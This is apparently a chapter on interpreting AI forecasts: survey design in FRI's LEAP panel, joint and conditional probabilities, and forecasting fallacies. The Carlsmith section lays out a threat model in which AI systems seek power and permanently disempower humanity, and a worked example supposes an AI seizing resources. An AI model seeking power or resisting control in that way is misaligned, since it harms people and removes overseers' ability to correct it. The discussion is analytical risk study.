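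AI forecasters are usually only partly independent of one another. They read the same news and see the same benchmark results, and many of them also read each other's work. The 59 answers from the summit therefore carry less information than 59 independent opinions would, and it's hard to say how much less.

Deferring to others is still sensible for an individual who wants the most accurate number for her own decisions, but it affects later averaging. Toby Ord's wide interval, for example, already takes other people's views into account, so averaging his forecast with theirs gives their views extra weight. The same happens when an analyst adjusts her estimate toward the ESPAI result and a reader then averages the two.

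The simplest remedy is to ask each forecaster for two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. The first is better for averaging, and the second is better when only one person's forecast is available. In a Delphi study, the answers given before the first feedback can serve as the first number. Forecasters rarely state which of the two they have published, so a reader who wants to combine several forecasts should at least check whether the forecasters cite one another.

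## Reading probabilities given to a set of scenarios

Some surveys describe several scenarios for a future year and have respondents divide 100% among them, instead of estimating when a milestone will arrive. This works only if the scenarios cover every possible outcome and no two of them can both come true.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI can write a publishable novel in 2030 and a 70% chance that it can do a paralegal's job that year. Forcing these probabilities to add up to 100% would distort her view, because both statements could be true or both could be false. The probabilities should add up to 100% across four scenarios: AI can do both, only write the novel, only do the paralegal's job, or do neither. If she gives a 50% chance to AI having both capabilities, the four scenarios get 50%, 10%, 20% and 20%, respectively.

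Each added capability doubles the number of scenarios, so ten capabilities would produce 1,024. Survey designers therefore write a few sketches that each combine many capabilities, and ask respondents which one fits best.

### Three versions of 2030

In the first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The full descriptions, which Murphy and colleagues print in an appendix, take up about three pages. These are some of the main points:

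| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Helps research teams make rapid advances, though not revolutionary ones | Turns years of research into days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
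| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Self-driving cars | Still can't go everywhere a human driver can | Can go everywhere a human driver can | Also go off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

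The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts if the computing costs no more than a 2025 professional's salary for the same working time and the AI is typically at least as reliable as that professional.

Taken literally, the three descriptions overlap and don't cover every case. An AI that can write a prize-worthy novel can also write a mediocre one, so a world with rapid progress presumably contains everything in the slow description. None of the descriptions would fit if AI stopped improving in 2025, or if AI did nearly all software jobs but no robot could load a dishwasher.

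FRI solved both problems by asking which scenario is the "best match". A world without progress counts as slow, the closest of the three scenarios, and AI far beyond the rapid description counts as rapid. Forecasters must also match the uneven world to a scenario, but FRI gave no rule for weighing software against dishwashers. Two people who agree about every capability in 2030 could therefore choose different scenarios.

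Leaving out "best match" makes a forecast sound much more specific than it is. FRI's announcement of the results at first gave a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the 23% is the chance that "rapid" is the best match, which it can be even if one of those things never happens. The joint probability of all three is presumably lower.

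### What the 23% referred to

In the original report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and 28% for the slow one. That leaves 49% for moderate progress. These are means, which FRI chose because they add up to 100%, while medians often don't. For example, if three people answer 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for every scenario is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%.

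However, FRI asked the experts to predict the result of a vote, not the chance of each scenario. The survey question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. FRI plans to hold the vote in December 2030, with the panel or a similar group of experts.

Yarrow Bouchard raised this in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). If one expert is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and another is 99% sure, both should answer 30%, so the answer doesn't show how sure they are. Similarly, an election forecast may give a candidate 55% of the vote and an 80% chance of winning.

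titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, then separated three numbers that are easy to confuse:

- The **chance of rapid progress** is how likely it is that progress really will have been rapid.
- The **chance of a "rapid" verdict** is how likely it is that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice.
- The **"rapid" vote share** is the percentage of panelists who will choose it.

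FRI asked for the vote share. But it described the question in a footnote as if it were about the chance of a verdict, and it reported the answers in the main text as the chance of rapid progress.

In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to pick it if progress isn't. Her chance of a "rapid" verdict is then:

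(23% × 90%) + (77% × 20%) = 20.7% + 15.4% = about 36%

Even if the panel had only a 10% chance of getting it wrong in either case, her answer would be 28%, still above her real belief. Titotal's claim that the two numbers match only if she thinks the panel can't be wrong isn't quite right, because the panel's two kinds of error can cancel. If the panel missed 10% of rapid worlds but wrongly picked "rapid" in only 3% of the others, her answer would be 23%, the same as her belief.

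To work out the vote share, suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The mean of her forecast is again about 36%. The median is 20%, because she gives that outcome a 77% chance. Which of these she should submit depends on how FRI scores the answers:

| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | 16 |
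| 36% | 868 | 25 |

Squaring punishes large misses heavily, so the mean does better under that rule, while the median does better when only the plain distance counts. titotal reports that FRI uses squared error, which makes 36% the best answer. (The post gives 20 people on a panel of 57, or 35%, and the small difference probably comes from rounding to whole people. It also mentions head counts of 49 and 13, but shares of 90% and 20% would be about 51 and 11 people.)

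The chance of a "rapid" verdict and the expected vote share for "rapid" are both 36% only because the example uses the same two percentages for each. If 60% of panelists would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 10% in any other, "rapid" would win the vote in every rapid world and in no other. The chance of a "rapid" verdict would then be 23%, and the expected vote share would be 21.5%.

### Working back from the vote share

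titotal's example starts with a 23% belief, but 23% is what the experts answered. A reader who wants to know what they believed has to run the calculation backwards:

chance of rapid progress = (predicted share − share if not rapid) / (share if rapid − share if not rapid)

The result depends on how the experts expected the panel to vote:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
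|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 13/80 = 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 3/70 = 4% |
| 60% | 10% | 13/50 = 26% |

The same survey result could therefore come from experts who gave rapid progress a 4% chance or a 26% chance. FRI didn't ask how the vote would go in each kind of world, so we can't choose between the rows. The table also treats all the experts as expecting the same voting pattern, which they surely didn't.

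It also assumes that people answered the question FRI asked, and many probably didn't. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. titotal points out that one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question, and that FRI dropped a different question, about students' use of AI, because so many people had misunderstood it. The report itself mixes up the three numbers, so a panelist in the middle of a long survey easily could too.

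Misreading by respondents could make the original report more accurate, because anyone who thought FRI wanted the chance of rapid progress gave the kind of number FRI first reported. The 23% is probably a mix of such answers and real predictions of the vote, in unknown proportions. It is weak evidence for any precise probability, though it suggests that few experts thought rapid progress was nearly certain.

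### FRI's correction and defense

FRI corrected the wording by early December 2025, about three weeks after publication. The report now gives the result as the average expert's prediction that 23% of LEAP panelists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. FRI made the same change to its announcement.

It also defended asking people to predict a vote instead of giving each scenario a direct probability. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, so FRI would have no outcome against which to check a direct probability. A vote has a definite result, so FRI can reward the people who predicted it well.

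Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the format separates a panelist's own view from the panel's. He imagined a panelist called Bob who will say that progress was rapid no matter what happens. Bob can still usefully forecast how his colleagues will vote, and FRI can score that forecast. One commenter added that asking people about others is a common way to get honest answers when they might be embarrassed to give their own view.

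titotal accepted that some questions should be scorable but replied that one number can't separate the two views. Take an answer of 50%. One person might give it because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognize it. Another might think rapid progress is nearly impossible but expect the panelists to vote more or less at random.

Karger also argued that the error hardly affected the report as a whole, because each of its five main findings has several pieces of evidence behind it. titotal largely agreed, since the affected question was one of 18. Still, it was one of only a few about AI progress in general, and FRI used it twice when announcing the results. People who want one number from a long report are likely to choose the one from this question.

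Scoring is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not a reason to leave out the direct question. titotal suggests asking for all of these:

1. the chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress;
2. the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice;
3. the share of panelists who will choose the right scenario if, for example, progress really is rapid.

FRI could score the answers about the panel later and report the direct probabilities as what experts believe. FRI wants to keep the survey short, but even the direct question plus one about the panel would have prevented most of the confusion.

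FRI already asks some direct questions of this kind. The same 2025 survey asked for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would reach each of six levels on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. FRI told panelists that nobody would resolve this question because it is "inherently subjective", and offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations instead.

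### Whether the slow scenario is slow enough

Bouchard's main objection was instead that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress, and respondents couldn't choose anything lower. Bouchard calls that scenario "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and suggests adding a lowest option in which AI more or less stagnates or improves only modestly.

Calling the slow scenario "AGI outright" is an exaggeration, because it falls far below the standard in LEAP's own AGI question. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult research problems, can't write a good novel alone and needs human help with the dishes.

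The robots are a better argument. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard gave the slow scenario's capabilities less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and compared them with other forecasts. Metaculus's median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about AI expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores around 2035. These forecasts suggest that the slow scenario was a strange choice for the minimum, but they don't show that it is unattainable by then, because both milestones sound harder than a slow robot that works in some homes with occasional help.

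One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for FRI, replied in the comments on Bouchard's original post, arguing that "best match" also covers slower futures and that the panelists can understand this. The author added that the question wasn't meant to measure extreme outcomes, and that more scenarios would tire respondents and make their answers worse. The author also said that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another commenter found that hard to believe and proposed asking separately what AI can do today, to separate disagreement about the present from the forecasts.

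The set covers every case, so the percentages can add up to 100%. But readers can't tell from the question how much of the 28% for "slow" belongs to futures with much less progress than the scenario describes. The original report made this worse by describing the slow scenario as a plateau with "few improvements in capabilities relative to today". The 28% also covers futures in which robots load dishwashers, but a reader of that description could easily take it as the chance that AI stalls.

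### How the choice of options can change the answers

The missing lower option could also have affected the other percentages, because people tend to start from an even split among the options they see and adjust too little. As a result, an outcome gets more probability when a survey divides it into more parts, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

For example, suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, but her answers move 30% of the way toward an even split. The list of options then changes her answer:

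| Options in the survey | Even split for rapid progress | Her answer for rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation, slow, moderate, rapid | 25% | 7% + 7.5% = 14.5% |
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 33% | 7% + 10% = 17% |
| Slow, moderate, rapid, extremely rapid | 50% (two options) | 7% + 15% = 22% |

Her belief is 10% throughout (the 7% is 70% of it), but a survey could report anything from 14.5% to 22%.

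The LEAP answers were not an even split, since "moderate" got 49% and the other scenarios got much less, but they could still be partly biased toward one-third each. If this bias had moved the answers 30% of the way there, the 23% for "rapid" would have started as (23% − 10%) / 70%, or about 19%, where the 10% is 30% of one-third. The 30% is invented, though, and experts who spend a long time on a survey may be less susceptible to the bias.

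Bouchard had a slightly different fear, that if "slow" already includes capable robots, respondents may treat that as the least they should expect and raise their forecasts for everything else. Asking only one version of the question can't reveal either effect. FRI could show half of the panel a fourth option, "AI barely improves after 2025", and compare the answers. The new option should take no probability from "rapid", because a future that is closest to "rapid" among the original options would still be closer to it than to stagnation. If the 23% for "rapid" fell noticeably, the choice of options would be the likely cause. The FRI author said that LEAP includes tests of how framing affects answers, but gave no results for this question.

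The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030 compared with current trends. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Splitting 100% evenly among the three groups gives each 33%, but splitting it evenly among the five scenarios gives each group 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on how many scenarios it contains. People who ask for probabilities should therefore decide on the groups first, and readers should check how many options each outcome had.

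### How FRI asked in 2026

In its AGI question from April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that a majority of the panel would agree. An answer of 80% therefore means an 80% chance of majority agreement, not an expected vote share of 80%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also repeated the question about AI's impact by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% probability to Level 8 (a "technology of the century" such as electricity), 24% to Level 9 (a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture), and 11% to Level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). The remaining 30% went to lower levels.

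Because the levels are in order, a reader can add up their probabilities, as with target years. The experts gave a 70% chance of Level 8 or higher and a 35% chance of Level 9 or higher. Reporting only that experts think AI will "most likely" be like electricity leaves out that they considered something bigger just as likely. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 34%, 23% and 8.5% for the top three levels.

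The next survey, conducted in May and June and reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), instead used the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions. Panelists forecast outcomes such as losses from cybercrime twice, once assuming slow progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. These forecasts don't have to add up to 100%, and they don't show how likely either scenario is.

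### Planning with and without probabilities

One response to such fragile numbers is to plan without them, which is roughly what Sarma and colleagues recommend in their RAND report. They advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging "rather than debate precise probabilities", especially where preparation is lacking. Governments plan for a conflict over Taiwan or another attack like September 11 even if they think the chance is low, and RAND wants them to treat AGI the same way.

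They also recommend choosing in advance the signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI that completes several-week software projects without help or the automation of more than half of AI research. An agency can watch for these signs without agreeing on a probability today.

This is good advice when preparation costs much less than the damage it prevents. Suppose a plan costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if progress is rapid. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of rapid progress is above 1%. LEAP's 23% could reflect any belief from 4% to 26%, all of which are above 1%, so there is no need to settle which is right.

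If the plan would prevent only $5 billion of damage, the threshold is 20%. The government should then go ahead if the probability is 26% but not if it is 4%, so it can't decide from a list of plausible scenarios alone. The same problem comes up when a government has five scenarios to prepare for and money for two plans. Even calling a scenario "plausible" is a rough judgment of its probability, and stating a number lets other people see and challenge that judgment.

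Sarma and colleagues also complain that a decision-maker can't tell from a forecast of 20% whether a policy would change that probability. But their remedy, asking for forecasts under different policies, requires more probabilities. So their advice is best taken as a warning against false precision. Planners can start with the scenarios, use a range such as "4% to 26%", and look for better numbers only if their decision would change within that range.

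A journalist with less room can still report the LEAP result in one sentence that says who answered, what they predicted and what the options were: "In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts predicted on average that 23% of the institute's expert panel would choose 'rapid progress' from three scenarios as the best match for AI's capabilities at the end of 2030."

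## Estimating the probability that several events all happen

FRI's survey didn't ask how likely it is that AI will have all the capabilities in the "rapid" scenario. A forecaster who wants that number can start with one event and add the others one at a time, asking how likely each is if all the earlier ones have happened. The product rule multiplies the answers:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

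The events can come in any order, but every factor after the first has to be a conditional probability. Many mistakes with long chains come from using an ordinary probability instead.

### What separate probabilities leave open

Forecasters often publish a probability for each event but not for all of them together. For example, one might give a 40% chance that by 2030 AI can complete month-long software projects alone, and a 30% chance that by then a robot can do the chores in any home. Given only these numbers, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

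The probability that both events happen can't be higher than 30%, the smaller of the two probabilities, because every future with both events includes the robot. It also can't be lower than the sum of the two probabilities minus 100%. Here the sum is only 70%, so the minimum is 0%, and the events might never happen together. If the probabilities were 80% and 70%, the sum would be 150%, and the probability of both would be at least 50%.

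If the two events are independent, the joint probability is 40% × 30% = 12%. But both probably depend on how fast AI improves. Say that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that the events are independent once we know which it is:

| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Household robot | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 35% | 1% | 18% |

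The separate probabilities are still 40% and 30%, but the joint probability is 18%, compared with 12% if the events were independent. If AI can do the software projects, progress was probably fast, so the chance of the robot rises from 30% to 18/40, or 45%.

The error grows with the number of events. If five events each have the robot's probabilities (50% if progress is fast, 10% if it is slow), the probability that all five happen is about 1.6%. Multiplying five 30% probabilities together gives 0.24%, less than a sixth of that. Correlation can also lower the joint probability, such as when two projects compete for the same chips or when success with one leads to a ban on the other.

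### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain about AI risk comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it as a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He then gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

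| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
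| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he noted that his estimate had risen to over 10%, but he didn't give new probabilities for the premises.

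The last four factors multiply to 9.9%, so even if he had become certain of the first two, the chain would have stayed just below 10%. He must have raised at least one of those four or given more weight to catastrophes outside the chain.

The second premise has largely come true. Carlsmith's main doubt was that planning and strategic awareness might not be useful, so companies would rely on collections of specialized tools instead, but they now compete to build AI agents that work through long tasks alone. The 65% for the first premise also looks too low, because Lifland and his co-authors expect AI that could replace all of a company's AI researchers by the end of 2027 if nobody slows it down. Raising both premises to 95% and leaving the others unchanged gives a joint probability of 8.9%. It is still uncertain whether such systems will seek power and whether people can stop them, which the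 later premises cover.

Carlsmith's result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises gives a joint probability of 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%. When he tried low and high estimates, the joint probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. Drawing the inputs at random from ranges narrowed the spread, but he notes that this misses some correlations. Someone who is too optimistic about one premise may well be too optimistic about all of them, in which case the errors don't cancel out.

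### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the same method in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of between about 10% and 45%. It had to be AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, also took the definition to require deployment on a large scale. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities:

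| By 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
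| 7. Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The third step lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) less cost-efficient than brains, and they expect better hardware to reduce that gap by at most about two orders of magnitude. AGI would then have to use about 1,000 times less computation than the brain. They are 80% sure that AGI will need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than the brain. A bell curve over orders of magnitude, centered on the brain's computation and fitted to that range, gives about a 17% chance that AGI will need at least 1,000 times less, which is close to their estimate of 16%.

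The estimate depends heavily on where the curve is centered. If the center were 100 times below the brain's needs, the same calculation would give 37% instead of 17%. The final answer would roughly double but stay below 1%.

None of the ten steps was clearly complete by late 2026, but events have overtaken some of the reasons behind the numbers:

- **Algorithms.** "No one knows how to do it" was a fair summary in 2023. If Lifland and his co-authors are even roughly right about 2027, 60% by 2043 is too low.
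- **Learning.** AI went from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 in about three years, less time than many people need to become good programmers. Learning on the job is another matter. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo still considered continual learning and the efficient use of data plausible obstacles in December 2025.
- **Running costs.** The same post argues that benchmark trends now provide better evidence about how much computation AGI needs than comparisons with the brain do. That doesn't show that $25 an hour is within reach, but it weakens the argument for 16%.
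- **Chips and power.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that anyone would invest enough if the returns were uncertain. By the end of 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was growing about fourfold a year, which makes the returns less doubtful, though growth like that may not last.

Changing these four steps to 90%, 70%, 40% and 70% (invented but not extreme numbers) raises the total tenfold, from 0.4% to 4%. This result still supports the two men's claim that readers who enter their own numbers will find it hard to get above 10%.

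The last five steps concern disasters and delays that could still happen. Together they give a 38% chance of avoiding derailment. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, the chance rises only to about 44% after three years without a derailment.

The demanding definition explains part of the gap with other forecasts. LEAP's AGI question, for instance, requires no robots and no mass production of chips. Without the fourth and fifth steps, the chain still gives only 1.4% by 2043, while LEAP's median expert gave about 20% by 2039. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about AI itself or from the method.

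### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) quotes and answers Yudkowsky's three complaints. One of Yudkowsky's two examples was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that people frozen after death can one day be revived (cryonics). The other was Nate Silver's six-stage analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump then won.

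Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people don't really condition on the earlier steps. He suspects that Silver imagined the later primaries using his original view of Trump, instead of the view he would hold after watching Trump win the early ones. Even people who know the rule tend to change their minds too little, because an imagined surprise affects them less than one they have seen.

Kaufman answers that he did condition each step on the earlier ones, but he agrees that this is hard to do fully and that the difficulty is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

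Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this complaint too. Their 46% for chips and power is much higher than their unconditional estimate, because a world close to AGI would build factories faster. They also point out that conditioning can lower a probability. They think a country about to lose its markets and military power to a rival's AGI is more likely to start a war, so success with the early steps makes the eighth step, avoiding war, less likely.

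Still, the steps may be more closely linked than their estimated probabilities reflect. AI that passes the third step probably needs much less computation than a brain, which would make the fifth step easier because the world would need fewer chips. The risk of derailment also depends on timing, since a war derails AGI by 2043 only if it comes before the work is finished or causes a long enough delay. If the technology were ready after ten years instead of twenty, the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment would rise from 38% to about 61%, assuming the same yearly risk.

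The second complaint is that a chain underestimates the probability of its conclusion if the conclusion could happen without one of the steps. Kaufman replies that he knew of no other route to revival with a significant chance of working. Carlsmith accepts this about his own chain and calls his 5% a lower bound, since a company might, for example, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept their steps general enough to cover different kinds of AI. This seems true of the algorithms but less true of the robots, which are necessary only because the definition includes nearly all valuable tasks.

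The third complaint is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who should say 97% might say 85%, which hardly matters once but matters a lot over ten steps:

| Probability of each step | All ten steps |
|---|---|
| 97% | 74% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 70% | 3% |

A skeptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. Kaufman says his first attempt had this problem, with several leftover categories adding up to a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons". He later fixed it. He also says he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough, so he had no motive to add steps.

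A person worried about AI can use the same trick. They could list six things that must all go right for humanity to stay in control, and give each an 80% chance of going right if the earlier ones do. Multiplying these gives a 26% chance of success and a 74% chance of disaster, although none of the six looks especially doubtful.

Carlsmith tried two remedies. He combined his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded the premises to ask whether each part of the disaster would fail to happen, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. The agreement is weak evidence because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and says he had become used to the six-step version. A better test would give the short and long versions to different people.

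Nate Soares, another AI risk researcher, praises the report's reasoning but calls its 5% estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Unlike a single number, a chain of probabilities at least lets two people find out where they disagree.

Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the shares that complete each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can measure each step with thousands of visitors, and nobody can measure the steps to AGI that way. He also acknowledges that two examples of failure don't show whether the method usually helps.

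The product rule is always correct, so the accuracy of the result depends on the inputs. A forecaster can check them by estimating the probability of the conclusion directly before multiplying. If her direct estimate is 20% and a five-step chain gives 3%, the steps would have to average about 72% instead of 50% to match the direct estimate. She can then look for steps that deserve higher probabilities, or decide that her direct estimate was wrong.

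### When a detailed story seems more likely

Direct estimates have a problem of their own, called the conjunction fallacy. It means judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. Consider these two statements:

1. An AI company loses control of one of its systems by 2030.
2. Hackers steal an AI model in 2028, rival companies cut back on safety tests to stay ahead, and one of them loses control of a system by 2030.

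The second statement can't be more likely than the first, because every future that fits the second also fits the first. The first also includes accidents without any hackers. The second may still feel more likely because it explains how the loss of control comes about.

Someone who gives the first statement 10% and the second 15% can lose money whatever happens. She should be willing to sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the first comes true, and to buy a similar ticket on the second for 15 cents. These two trades leave her down 5 cents. If the ticket she bought pays $1, she owes $1 on the ticket she sold, because the second statement can be true only if the first is.

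AI Impacts' 2023 survey showed a similar pattern between groups. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was higher among respondents asked about loss of control than among those asked about AI advances of any kind. A forecaster who sees both questions together can check that the broader one gets at least as much probability.

Adding detail to a scenario such as *AI 2027* therefore shouldn't make it more believable. A reader may still learn from the details about a route to the outcome that she hadn't thought of. That is a good reason to raise her probability for the outcome as a whole, but the exact story should get only a small part of that probability.

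People tend to underestimate an event's probability when they split it into necessary steps and overestimate it when they tell it as a story. Using both methods and comparing the results is safer than relying on only one.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

Good conditional probabilities are hard to get because people rarely think about them until someone asks. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an FRI method for finding the right questions. A conditional tree starts with an event and divides into two branches, one where the event happens and one where it doesn't. Each branch shows the probability of a later outcome in that case, and can divide again at another event.

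FRI interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each first estimated the probability that AI would, by 2100, cause human extinction, defined in this study as a population below 5,000. They then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change this probability a lot. FRI turned their suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen.

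Here is how one such set of answers works, with invented numbers. A forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI system will seize resources and force its developers to shut it down by 2050. She gives extinction a 12% chance if that happens and 2% if it doesn't:

| | Probability | Extinction, if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident happens | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| It doesn't happen | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
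| Total | 100% | | 3.0% |

The last column contains joint probabilities, and their sum has to equal her overall probability of extinction. If she had said 5% at the start, she would need to change at least one of her answers.

The tree also shows how much she can expect to learn. There is a 10% chance that her estimate will rise by 9 points and a 90% chance that it will fall by 1 point, so the average change, ignoring direction, is 1.8 points. If direction is included, the changes cancel out. If they didn't, she should revise her estimate now. Another event might raise the estimate to 50%, but if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the average change is about 0.1 points. McCaslin and colleagues use a more refined measure based on this idea, called the value of information.

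Nine of the 13 new questions tested were more informative than all 10 of the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The most informative was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response.

Only eight people made these forecasts, often very quickly and about tiny probabilities. The experts were all very worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion. The published diagram of the experts' views combines their forecasts rather than showing any one expert's tree. Because the experts had answered different questions, FRI started with their average extinction probability of 17% and adjusted it by the average change for each event.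 The diagram is useful for seeing what worries the group, but it is a poor source of exact joint probabilities.

### Eight experts and ten superforecasters

In a 2025 pilot, METR and FRI used conditional questions for a nearer event, a threefold acceleration of AI progress. They asked whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines greater computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

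| Median probability of the acceleration | 8 experts | 10 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition shrinks the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about whether AI would become so capable, and much less about what would happen next. Forecasts changed little when they assumed good scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, because many forecasters already expected such scores by 2027. Expert forecasters thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

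Neither column gives the joint probability of month-long projects and acceleration, because calculating it also requires the probability of month-long projects (the condition), which METR's summary doesn't report. The limits from the start of this section still restrict what that probability could be. If one person held the superforecasters' median views, her joint probability would be 18% times the probability of the condition, and it couldn't exceed 8%, her probability of acceleration. She could therefore give the condition a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%. For the experts, the same calculation gives a limit of 98%, which is too high to be very informative.

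The experts' median hardly moved, which is surprising because the condition sounds so important. Perhaps most of them already expected AI to reach this level, or perhaps individual changes in opposite directions cancelled out. With only eight experts, one changed answer can make a noticeable difference.

METR and FRI also asked about four extreme effects on society, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each effect, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap between them remained.

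The written explanations show one reason. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided, so the two groups were partly imagining different futures under the same condition. People who write conditional questions should say what else forecasters may assume. Before multiplying the answers, anyone using them should check that the answers are based on the same condition.

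### Counting simulated runs

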